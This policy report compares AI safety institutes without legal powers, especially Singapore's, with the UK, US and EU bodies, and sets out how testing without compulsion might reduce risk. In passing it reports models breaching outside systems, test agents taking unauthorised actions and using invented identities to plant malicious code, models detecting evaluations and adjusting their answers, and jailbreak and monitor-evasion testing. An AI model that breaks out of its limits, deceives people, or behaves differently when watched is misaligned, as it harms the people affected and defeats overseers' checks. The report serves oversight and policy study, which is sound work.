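# AI safety institutes without regulatory powers in Singapore, India and Australia

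## What an AI safety institute is, and which ones can compel developers

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and advises the state. Britain and the United States founded the first two in November 2023, and about a dozen governments have followed, including Singapore, India and Australia. The institutes in those three countries can study models, test those they can get access to, and report their findings to ministers, but they cannot order a developer to do anything. People who follow them disagree about whether such institutes meaningfully reduce the risk of a disaster, give their governments a seat in international talks, or do a bit of both.

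### Frontier models and the harms people fear from them

The models at issue are general-purpose. One system can write text, produce code, answer science questions and increasingly act as an agent that plans and carries out a chain of steps on a computer with little supervision. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so a frontier model from 2024 is an ordinary one now. Few companies build frontier models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that firms with headquarters in the United States and China develop most of the leading ones. Some developers, especially Chinese ones, publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then run such an open-weight model, and nobody can recall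 it.

Catastrophic risk here means mass harm through chemical or biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or loss of human control over AI systems. The evidence on weapons is mostly that tests have not ruled out the risk. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) recorded that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because their own tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. AI-assisted cyberattacks are already happening. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of them in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Evidence on loss of control came from laboratory experiments until 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and four versions of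 Anthropic's Claude also breached outside systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. These break-ins were far from catastrophic. But the directors of the UK institute wrote to the prime minister in late November that AI capabilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee them, though they were "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

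Everyday harms are the other family: bias, scams, deepfakes, data leakage, poor performance in local languages. These have victims already. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, lists nudify apps, voice cloning and chatbots that have isolated teenagers among the harms that Australians face today. (She is a professor of law at the University of Sydney.)

An institute with a small budget has to decide how much to spend on each family of risks, and governments disagree about the split. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier, dropping bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that for India and the Global South AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness. The families also overlap,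 since the skill that lets a model write a convincing scam email is also useful to someone attacking a power company.

### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. To test whether a model could help a hacker, for example, testers set up an isolated computer with a security flaw, hide a string of characters behind the flaw, give the model the tools a human intruder would use, and tell it to fetch the string. The model passes if it returns the right string. The testers repeat this over many tasks, rate each task by how much experience a human would need to solve it, and report the share the model solved.

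In the UK institute's extensive cyber testing, models' success rate rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, and in that period a model first completed a task that can demand ten years of human experience, according to the personal blog hey.paris, which summarises the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute first found that the length of cyber tasks models can complete alone doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it put the doubling time at under five months.

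Other evaluations test a model's safeguards. Testers try to prompt the model into giving help that its developer trained it to refuse, then tell the developer which methods worked so it can block them.

How much a government learns from testing a model depends on when the testers get access and how much of the model they can examine. Pre-deployment access lets them test it before the public can use it. Testers with black-box access can only query the model, while those with white-box access can also examine its weights and inner workings. Deeper access matters more than it used to because models have become better at telling a test from real use. Bengio and colleagues list this among the main developments of the past year and warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Passing a safety test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, though failing one is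 still fairly solid evidence of danger.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

In November 2023 the British government invited other governments and the leading AI companies to a summit at Bletchley Park. The summit's declaration named misuse, control and cybersecurity as particular safety risks at the frontier of AI, and also acknowledged wider concerns such as fairness and privacy. The British and American institutes date from the same month. The summit also commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, and Australia, India and Singapore all have nominees on its advisory panel.

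The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, made other governments feel they should copy what had been two national experiments. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration. They supported one another's efforts to "create or expand" safety institutes or similar bodies, and agreed to cooperate on safety research through networks between them. In an annexed statement of intent, they said they would look for ways to make their testing methods compatible and to share information about models' capabilities and risks and about safety incidents where appropriate, leaving each government to decide what it shares. India did not sign the leaders' declaration but joined the broader ministerial statement the next day.

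The Seoul texts are not legally binding and contain no deadline or penalty. Australia announced its institute only in November 2025, eighteen months after the Seoul summit. The international network of institutes, which grew out of the summit and began work in November 2024, also rests on non-binding commitments.

Sixteen companies also promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks, define the threshold at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that threshold. Companies have kept part of this promise. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. But each company sets its own threshold and judges for itself whether it has crossed it, so a government tester might provide the missing independent check.

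### What it means to compel

Compelling a developer means demanding something from it under legal authority, with a penalty for refusal. A state might demand roughly four things: information, such as test results or an account of an incident; access, so that its own testers can use the model; changes, such as a stronger safeguard before release; or a halt to training, to release, or to a service already running. Each goes further than the one before, and a body may well hold the earlier powers without the later ones.

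Britain's AI safety institute is the best-funded and the one others imitate, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says it has no regulatory role. Companies cooperate by choice, the committee notes, so nothing obliges them to hand over a new model before launch, report an incident, or act when they disagree with the institute about whether a model is safe. Disagreement is the hardest case, because a company that willingly lends its model for testing may be less cooperative if the testers later advise against a launch it has already announced.

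The MPs want to leave the institute as it is and create a separate regulator. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the regulator would be able to make developers submit their safety claims to outside checks, order a pause in risky training runs and tests, hold back or ban a release, and take a running service offline. Ministers would decide what risks are acceptable, the institute would supply the evidence, and the regulator would enforce those limits.

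So far the British government has moved more slowly than that. On 19 October it tabled an amendment to a cyber security bill that would help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said the plans announced a week earlier contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that even a reporting duty might apply only to the operators of essential services, as the victims of an attack, and not to AI companies. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published after the prime minister appeared before MPs on 30 November, the government still only asks companies to be transparent and to work with the institute.

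The European Union is the exception. Its AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, powers over general-purpose models on the EU market. The strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained using more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2026, so it has little enforcement record. Developers don't need approval before launching a model, and the Office intervenes afterwards if it finds a reason to.

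The table gives the position in late 2026, with budgets in Australian dollars. They are approximate.

| Body | Information | Access for testing | Changes or a halt | Penalty for refusal | Yearly budget (A$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | May demand documents and answers | May run its own evaluations, including through source code | May require safeguards, and may restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Part of the Commission's budget; no comparable figure |
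| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Voluntary | None | None | About 120 million |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Voluntary | Voluntary, under agreements with companies | None | None | About 15 million (up to US$10 million in fiscal 2024) |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Voluntary | Voluntary | None | None | About 10 million (50 million over five years) |

The British and Canadian figures come from *AI on a budget*, Dudley-Nicholson's report for the newswire Australian Associated Press. She writes only "dollars", but Weatherall's figures are consistent with her meaning Australian dollars. Weatherall gives A$50 million over five years for Canada, and A$460 million for Britain from a spending review that covers several years.

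The three bodies without powers sit inside government departments. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), by the UK institute's two directors, describes the institute as "a research organisation" within the science ministry. The American centre belongs to the Commerce Department, and its access rests on agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, when the centre was still called the AI Safety Institute.

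### Why the lack may matter more in a smaller state

The British and American institutes manage without legal powers because they have substitutes for law. Most of these substitutes don't transfer to other countries, so their example doesn't show that Singapore, India and Australia can do the same.

Location is the most obvious source of leverage over developers. The American developers are subject to American courts and want American government contracts, and since January 2026 California has required the largest of them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A country with no frontier developer based there may get access to a model only after its worldwide release, when testing is, as hey.paris puts it, "less prevention than documentation".

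Money also matters, because a voluntary arrangement lasts only as long as the developer gets something out of it, usually skilled people who find problems its own staff missed. The UK institute has been able to hire senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Australia's has about A$30 million over four years, with A$3.5 million in its first financial year. By Weatherall's figure, OpenAI spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025, or a little over US$2 million an hour, so the Australian institute's first-year budget would have covered about an hour. The UK institute's budget is also tiny by that measure, but it is enough to make the institute useful to companies in a few specialised fields.

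The threat of legislation can also lead companies to cooperate, partly to avoid being forced to later. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, maintained that threat in October when he said "we will legislate wherever necessary", though Polo found his plans vague. The threat is weaker in a light-touch state, which relies on voluntary guidance and existing law. Existing law covers a fair number of everyday harms, because fraud and privacy breaches are illegal whatever tool is used. It offers much less protection against a model that could help design a pathogen but has not yet hurt anybody. Australia was once heading for binding rules. Dudley-Nicholson reports that its institute replaced an advisory body that people expected to produce mandatory guardrails. In November 2026 the government changed course again and decided to add a regulator that can impose penalties.

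There is a good argument, though, that legal powers would not do much for a small state either. The Trump administration for a time blocked testing bodies outside the United States from frontier models, and the UK institute resumed its tests, including those of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, only in October 2026, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports. A British law would hardly have overridden an American order, and an Australian law would have been even less likely to. The EU's powers have force because few companies would give up the European market, whereas a developer could leave Singapore with little loss. India is probably in a stronger position than its institute's lack of authority suggests, because it has an enormous number of users.

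Anyone can test open-weight models without permission, and no order to halt can retrieve them once they are released. A state with little expertise of its own can also draw on the UK institute's, which the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has offered to other countries. On balance, a smaller state probably loses more from having no law, mainly access to models before release and some recourse when a company ignores a warning. How much more it loses depends on whether its market is big enough for a penalty to matter to the company.

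### How the institutes' publications sort

An institute that cannot give orders acts mostly through what it finds out and publishes, so the subjects it studies are a fair guide to which risks it could affect. The three institutes' output falls under five headings. Chemical and biological work is about whether a model could help someone make or spread a weapon. Offensive cyber covers models that find and exploit security flaws. Loss of control includes deception, evasion of oversight, and agents that act outside their instructions, alone or in groups. Everyday harms are those described above. Methods and governance covers testing tools, standards, guidance and policy papers that are not specific to one risk. The UK institute's free testing software, Inspect, would be a typical example.

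Each publication goes under the harm it studies, whatever technique it uses. If it studies several harms, it goes under the one that most of its pages cover. Some cases are awkward, such as tests in which an agent leaks a customer's data. These go under everyday harms if the agent handled a file carelessly, and under loss of control if it leaked the data after ignoring an instruction to stop.

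## How testing without legal powers could reduce catastrophic risk

A test result lowers a risk only if somebody acts on it. An institute without compulsory powers depends on others to act: the developer who can fix a flaw, the minister who can respond to a warning, the standards body that can adopt a method, researchers elsewhere, and perhaps a future regulator that will need the institute's staff. Each gives a different theory of change, meaning the steps by which an activity should produce its effect. In every case, what matters is the institute's marginal contribution, which is what it adds beyond what developers and larger institutes would have found anyway.

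### Developers who fix the flaw

The shortest chain runs through the developer, which closes a gap that the institute has reported before an attacker finds it.

The American centre did this with ChatGPT Agent, a version of OpenAI's chatbot that can browse websites and run programs for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the centre's testers found two security flaws that they at first thought useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. The testers then combined the flaws with a method for hijacking the AI agent, and this attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and posed as the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

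The UK institute's work with OpenAI dealt more directly with catastrophic risk. From May 2025 its testers attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, looking for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past a model's safeguards on any dangerous question. OpenAI gave them prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models with some refusals removed, and access to the reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for misuse. The testers repeatedly attacked the safeguards and OpenAI strengthened them in response, through the release of GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week, and the testers filed more than a dozen detailed reports. By the end the testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker.

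This is OpenAI's own account, and companies choose which collaborations to publicise. OpenAI also cites more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards, so it might have found some of the flaws without the institute. But the reports led to specific changes, which is better evidence than anyone has for the other routes.

For this testing to reduce risk, the institute needs the model early enough, testers who can find what the company's staff missed, and a flaw that the company can fix at a price it will accept. Delaying a launch costs much more than tightening a filter, and OpenAI's account includes no case in which a government tester's finding delayed a launch. The company also has to release the version that the institute tested. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) warns of a "bait-and-switch", because a small later change can override a model's safety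 features and make the test results irrelevant to the product people use.

Testing without legal powers can fail at the first step, when a developer refuses access. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test its Mythos 5.1 model before release. Later testing can still find problems, as *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) points out, but it comes too late to change the safeguards before launch.

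Testing can also do damage. In cyber tests that the UK institute ran in the summer of 2026, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, Ticong reports. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The institute had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. After the institute reported that OpenAI's models had also gone beyond the scope of testing, OpenAI promised clearer rules for reporting such incidents. A small institute running dangerous tests needs containment at least as good as Britain's, which costs money.

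### Warnings to ministers and regulators

Developers can't patch some dangers, either because the model's weights are already public or because the dangerous skill is the one customers pay for. A government can still prepare by warning hospitals and power companies, paying for better defences, or keeping the model out of its own departments. This only works if the institute learns something the government didn't know and explains it in time, and if whoever hears the warning is able and willing to act on it.

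The British AI Security Institute gives this as one of the two purposes of its safeguards work; the other is to help developers. But a stated purpose is little evidence that ministers act differently because of the work.

A government body has an advantage over a university or a charity in testing AI models. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that institutes may benefit from sensitive information held by other agencies. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) makes a related point about governments' expertise in national security. For example, an intelligence agency might know which step of making a weapon a particular group is stuck on, and a tester who knew that could check whether a model would help with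 it.

Institutes can report a danger more easily than they can report good news, because a clean result can't rule a danger out, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out. A minister who hears "we found nothing" may therefore relax without good reason. Ministers can also do little about a warning. After the UK directors' letter of November 2026, the British government was still only asking companies to cooperate, though only a few days had passed, which is too soon to judge.

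The Ada Lovelace Institute would prefer institutes to work with sector regulators, testing AI products where people use them. It suggests starting with tools the British government was trying out. That would probably reduce everyday harms more than catastrophic ones, since no sector regulator is responsible for a model that could help design a pathogen.

### Test methods that become standards

An institute can write down how to run a good test, and other institutes can try the method. If a standards body or regulator then adopts it, companies may use it, even ones that have never dealt with the institute, because their customers, insurers or governments expect them to.

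The safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul typically contain no numerical risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Outsiders have rarely checked whether companies follow them, partly because no standard audit exists. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) singled out these frameworks as a subject on which the network should work towards agreement. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends that institutes develop thresholds and documented test methods for open-weight releases, where timing matters most because nobody can recall published weights.

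Standards can also inform law. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the American institute's original task as writing technical guidance that could support rules in every federal agency.

Companies might follow a standard that no law requires if doing so helped them sell their products. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), which Microsoft helped to pay for, makes this case by comparing AI with cars. An American road safety agency crash-tests new cars and gives them up to five stars. Most manufacturers take part willingly because safety helps sell cars, and CSIS thinks AI developers could advertise good test results in the same way.

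The comparison with car safety ratings works better for everyday harms than for catastrophic ones. Someone who buys a safer car protects herself, but a firm that buys a chatbot gains almost nothing from the chatbot refusing to help a stranger make a pathogen. The road agency can also order recalls and set minimum standards by law, in addition to awarding stars. Without such powers, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), voluntary governance produces "a floor that binds only the signatories", and the developer most likely to cause a disaster may not be one of them.

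### Research that other people use

An institute can publish a tool or a finding without any company's consent and let others do the testing. With open-weight models, it can also run the underlying experiments without consent. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that Britain's free Inspect software would survive the closure of the institute that wrote it. The UK institute has also worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. A developer or regulator could adopt safety cases without the institute testing anything.

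The weakness of this route is that its influence is hard to trace, and a tool that nobody uses has no effect. Some findings are also too useful to attackers to publish, and a new institute can easily repeat an older one's work. Araujo and colleagues think returns will plausibly diminish as more countries run the same general tests, and they suggest that each country specialise. Japan and the Netherlands, which are important to the supply of chips, could study how to govern computing power, and smaller countries could share a regional institute. But they acknowledge that some redundancy is useful as an extra line of defence.

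A country might also rely mainly on other countries' evaluations. Japan's institute announced that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to draw on other institutes' evaluations. CSIS favours this sort of division of labour because it saves money and staff time. In 2024 it counted the institutes of Singapore, the United States and Britain among the more mature ones that could take on more of the shared work, and expected Australia to contribute in more specialised ways.

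### Expertise ready for a law

Governments can write rules faster, and probably better, if they already employ people who have tested AI models. When the first chair of the UK institute arrived in June 2023, the science ministry had one AI researcher. Nearly a year later the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute (2024). A regulator starting without staff would have had to do that hiring after the law passed.

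*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) similarly argued that voluntary schemes could help build the infrastructure that formal regulation needs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches how voluntary testing might lead to regulation. Companies would first share the results of their own tests, then outside bodies such as the institutes would begin running tests, and eventually a regulator would use the evidence to decide whether a company may release a model. No country has yet gone through all these stages.

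The expertise is useful only if the law is passed, the staff are still there, and the new regulator listens to them. An institute could also make the law less likely. Araujo and colleagues report the concern that a comfortable voluntary relationship reduces the appetite for regulation, and a minister can point to the institute when asked what the government is doing. Governments can also easily redirect institutes that have no statute. The UK institute's mandate, for example, changed twice in its first 15 months. Australia may be the first of the three countries to learn how much an existing institute helps, because it now plans a regulator.

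### A simple model of the developer route

Some simple arithmetic helps to separate what legal powers would change from what money would change. For the route through developers, suppose that

Effect = R × F × A

R is the share of dangerous models that the institute reaches before release. F is the chance that the institute finds a serious flaw that others missed in a model it reaches. A is the chance that the developer acts on the finding. Multiplying the three gives the share of dangerous models that become safer before release because of the institute. Every figure in this table is invented, since nobody has measured R, F or A for any institute.

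| Case | R | F | A | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No powers | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Powers | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0855 |
| No powers, more money and skill | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| Powers, little skill | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.0171 |
| No powers, after a larger institute that uses different methods | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| No powers, after a larger institute that uses the same methods | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0025 |
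| Powers, after a larger institute that uses the same methods | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.00855 |

Without powers, the institute makes 25 in every 1,000 dangerous models safer. With powers it makes about 85 safer, 3.4 times as many, because a law raises both R and A. Money and skill raise F. To match the institute with powers, an institute without them would have to raise F from 0.1 to about 0.34, which means finding a serious missed flaw in a third of the models it tests. But a regulator with powers and few good testers can do worse than a skilled institute that relies on goodwill, because the terms multiply and a very low F makes the whole product small.

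The last three rows matter most for a small country. Suppose a larger institute has already tested the model and found 60% of the serious flaws that the company missed, and the company has fixed those. If the smaller institute's chance of finding a flaw is independent of the larger one's, its F falls from 0.1 to 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. If it reruns the larger institute's published tests, it will mostly find the same flaws, so F might be 0.01. Its effect would then be a tenth of the original 0.025, and even strong legal powers would raise it to only about a third of the original. A small institute does better to test what the larger one hasn't, such as attacks in languages that the larger one's testers don't speak.

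The model treats all dangerous AI models alike, though a company might withhold the very one that most needs testing. Its figures for legal powers assume a market that developers won't leave. In a smaller country, a law might raise R and A to only 0.6 each, which gives 0.036, a modest gain on 0.025. The model also ignores fixes after release, including the repair to ChatGPT Agent, whose released version the American testers were probing. Such fixes have some value. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, describes risk management before deployment as often insufficient by itself, because a model may become dangerous after release.

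### Where the published analyses disagree

Araujo and colleagues studied the "first wave" of AI safety institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, and see their lack of regulatory powers as part of the design. They credit the institutes with being small, expert and quick, and think that leaving regulation to others spares them bureaucracy and political fights. But they also think the threat of enforcement probably made companies more willing to share their models. If so, voluntary testing would weaken once companies stopped believing the threat.

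The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that the UK AI Safety Institute needs legal powers to demand models, training data and documents, and to block releases, as drug regulators can. By May 2024, it noted, three of the four major developers had failed to give the UK institute the pre-release access it had asked for. Companies that did cooperate usually gave only black-box access, without showing it the training data. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and that a levy on industry may have to pay for this one.

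The Ada Lovelace Institute also thinks current tests are poor, which is in tension with its view that a regulator should be able to ban a model based on them. Developers can game the tests by training on the questions, and testing a model reveals little about the products that companies build on it. The argument for giving a regulator this power anyway is that test methods will serve the public only when a regulator can insist on better ones, as happened with drug trials. That is plausible, though it probably means accepting some bad decisions in the early years. The institute has held to its view since. Its July 2024 report, which UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI* summarises, again raised the possibility of blocking releases. By August 2025 it was asking what powers of intervention a British AI bill would give regulators, according to MLex's *UK AI bill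 must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025).

CSIS is less worried by the absence of powers, although it lists nine functions that members of the network might perform and finds that only the EU's office has a regulatory one. It argues that safety work builds trust, and that trust speeds up adoption. This is a reasonable argument for having an institute, but a weaker one for expecting it to prevent a catastrophe, since people can trust a dangerous product.

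Work from 2026 focuses more on how much testers can see inside a company. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates the UK institute on six criteria and gives its lowest mark, "failing", for the power to correct a problem. The paper nevertheless predicts that mandatory evaluation will be "necessary but not sufficient", because models can detect that they are being tested, with a cited accuracy as high as 80%, and adjust their answers. In the model above, a law would raise R and A, but this behaviour would lower F for every tester, with or without legal powers.

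*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for outside auditors who get secure access to companies' private information and check their safety claims against it. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) go further and propose that independent evaluators work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. They argue that many of the risks now come from how developers use their own models internally, which a tester who queries a model from outside can't see.

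Two trials lend some support to the argument made by Charnock and colleagues. In March 2026 one person from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but they could not query the model involved. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board and, if that fails, to a government body. An institute in a small country could perhaps be one such body. This would cost less than a large testing team, but it would need ministers able to act on the information.

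### The case for staying voluntary

People who want institutes to remain without legal powers can point to the UK institute, which has earned enough trust to test models before deployment, with operational access that no other independent body had achieved, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026). Voluntary work is also quick. OpenAI and the British testers changed their plans from week to week, which a regulator would struggle to do if it had to make formal requests and allow for appeals.

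The best argument for testing without legal powers is that companies may be more candid. A company that shows half-finished safeguards to a body that can fine it may be handing over evidence against itself, so its lawyers will tell it to share as little as it can. Legal powers could then raise R and A but lower F, because the testers would see less. In the invented example, with R at 0.95 and A at 0.9, legal powers do net harm only if F falls from 0.1 to below about 0.03, a drop of about 70%. That could happen if the law led only to black-box access and the voluntary arrangement had included white-box access. It seems unlikely if the law guaranteed deep access.

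The first objection is that a company can withdraw its trust whenever it likes. In September 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from the British testers, though its chief executive also committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. Later that month Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the UK institute might lose early access to new models from both companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites a study that found companies had kept their voluntary commitments unevenly.

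Other industries combine inspection with legal powers. Charnock and colleagues list nuclear power, banking and meat production among those where on-site checks are common, and the American examples they cite are based on statute. Companies presumably tell these inspectors less than they would tell a voluntary partner, but the inspectors don't need to be invited.

British MPs have proposed a separate regulator, which could help companies stay candid with the institute that tests their models. Araujo and colleagues also favour leaving regulation to other agencies, though they think rules might be technically sounder if one body had both the expertise and the powers. Separation may not preserve candour if the institute must report everything to the regulator, because companies will then treat its testers as informants. But if it reports nothing, the regulator loses its best evidence. It might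 work to require the institute to report only serious flaws that a company has refused to fix.

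## Singapore's institute, a designated university research centre

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media and also promotes the digital economy, is the lead agency for the Singapore AI Safety Institute. This puts a regulator in charge of testing AI models, whereas British MPs want separate bodies to test and regulate them. The overlap matters less than it might because IMDA has no binding rules on frontier models to enforce. The institute's scientific work is based at the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), which had worked on privacy and other "trust technologies" for about a year and a half when IMDA gave it the national role.

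### A privacy centre takes on AI safety

Josephine Teo, the minister responsible for digital policy, announced the centre in June 2022. IMDA and the National Research Foundation, which funds public research, put in S$50 million, and IMDA chose NTU as the host. Trust technologies are tools that give people reason to rely on digital systems, such as software that lets two companies analyse their combined data without showing each other the records. According to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, the centre was to work on data sharing, secure computation, digital identity and the accreditation of digital products. AI fell mainly under accreditation, as one of the things the centre would learn to audit. The centre would also train at least 100 people and help universities and companies turn research into products.

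IMDA designated the centre as Singapore's AI safety institute on 22 May 2024, according to the Digital Trust Centre's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). That was one day after the leaders' declaration at the Seoul summit. Singapore could move so quickly because the centre already had a host, a grant and a director, the NTU professor Lam Kwok Yan, who still runs it.

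IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* lists four research areas for the new role: testing methods, safe design and deployment, policy, and "content assurance", meaning ways to reduce the risks of AI-generated material. The institute was also to give IMDA "science-based input" for its work on AI governance. The Digital Trust Centre continued its earlier work, and in November 2026 it still listed its objectives as helping industry go digital and building local talent, so that Singapore would be a trusted hub for the digital economy.

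### Who decides what

According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* page, IMDA develops baseline policy, deals with foreign institutes and governments, and works with the university centre on the technical side. The university can advise on policy but does not set it. An earlier version of the institute's mission said that the institute itself would "develop policies". The change may only be in the wording, since IMDA was a partner in the institute then too.

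In practice IMDA also does much of the testing. IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran the institute's best-known exercise, a red-teaming challenge in late 2024, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). Officials from IMDA's AI governance and safety team also organised the 2026 challenge. IMDA is also studying how chatbots persuade people, together with the American safety non-profit FAR.AI, according to *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026). From outside, it is hard to tell how much of the institute's testing the university's researchers do.

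IMDA describes itself as an economic developer, a regulator and a "social leveler" that tries to make sure nobody is left behind. It sees the combination as a strength, and it probably is one for everyday harms. A company that wants to sell a chatbot in Thailand benefits if the chatbot behaves well in Thai, so an agency that promotes AI has good reason to test for that. Combining the roles is harder for catastrophic risks, because a warning that delayed a frontier model could slow the growth IMDA is supposed to promote.

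Singapore also has a financial stake in one of the developers, Anthropic. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led the company's US$30 billion funding round in February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models*. A tester inside the state's economic agency will therefore find it harder to prove that it hasn't softened a finding, though the investment doesn't mean anyone at IMDA would do so.

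### The S$50 million is not a safety budget

The S$10 million a year often quoted as the institute's budget is the centre's S$50 million grant averaged over five years. It is misleading to compare this figure, a little over A$11 million, with Canada's roughly equal funding for its safety institute, because the Singapore grant funds a centre with a much wider remit.

The grant started on 1 October 2022, almost 20 months before the designation, so a third of its five years had passed before the institute existed. It also funds work on all the trust technologies. The Digital Trust Centre's *About Us* page describes research grants, sandboxes for companies, engineering help for start-ups and the training of researchers. As an illustration, if the centre spread its money evenly over its four original areas and only accreditation counted as AI safety, safety would get S$2.5 million a year. The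 centre's web pages don't give the real split, which has probably shifted towards AI since 2024.

The grant also presumably excludes the salaries of the IMDA officials who run the challenges and negotiate with foreign institutes, since these would come from IMDA's own budget. The S$10 million overstates what the university centre spends on AI safety and may miss a large part of what the government spends. It is therefore not a sound basis for ranking Singapore's institute against others by budget.

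The number of staff is also unclear, as the institute's description of itself gives no headcount. The figure of 100 on several official pages is a target for training people in all areas of digital trust, many of whom will have gone on to work elsewhere. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) quotes three named IMDA officials who work on AI governance and safety, but the team may well be bigger.

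In January 2026, after the designation, the government announced S$1 billion in new funding for AI research between 2025 and 2030, Malay Mail (2026) reported. Some of it will go to new centres of excellence that will work on long-term, difficult questions. Safety researchers could compete for some of the money, but it is for AI research in general, and the institute has no obvious claim on it.

The centre's original five-year grant, which began in October 2022, runs out at the end of September 2027. In November 2026 its home page still mentioned only that grant. The money came from a national research plan called RIE2025, and the next plan, RIE2030, is the natural place to look for a successor. RIE2030 is worth S$37 billion, according to CNA's *Singapore steps up efforts to turn research into real-world impact* (2026). One of its new schemes pays to develop early-stage technology from public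 research until private investors will take it on. This might suit a privacy tool, but a test that shows a foreign company's model to be unsafe has no obvious investor.

If the government renews the grant unchanged, the institute will keep sharing a budget with work on digital identity and secure computation. Separate funding would give the institute its first safety budget and make it possible to see how much Singapore spends on AI safety. IMDA could also let the university's role lapse and continue the work alone, since its own officials already run the best-known tests.

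### What the institute has published and tested

The table groups the main work of the institute and IMDA by the type of harm studied. The work on social effects covers people who become emotionally dependent on chatbots or hand over too much of their thinking to them.

| Subject | Work to date |
|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | None listed |
| Offensive cyber | None listed |
| Loss of control | No tests listed; some overlap with the report on AI agents below |
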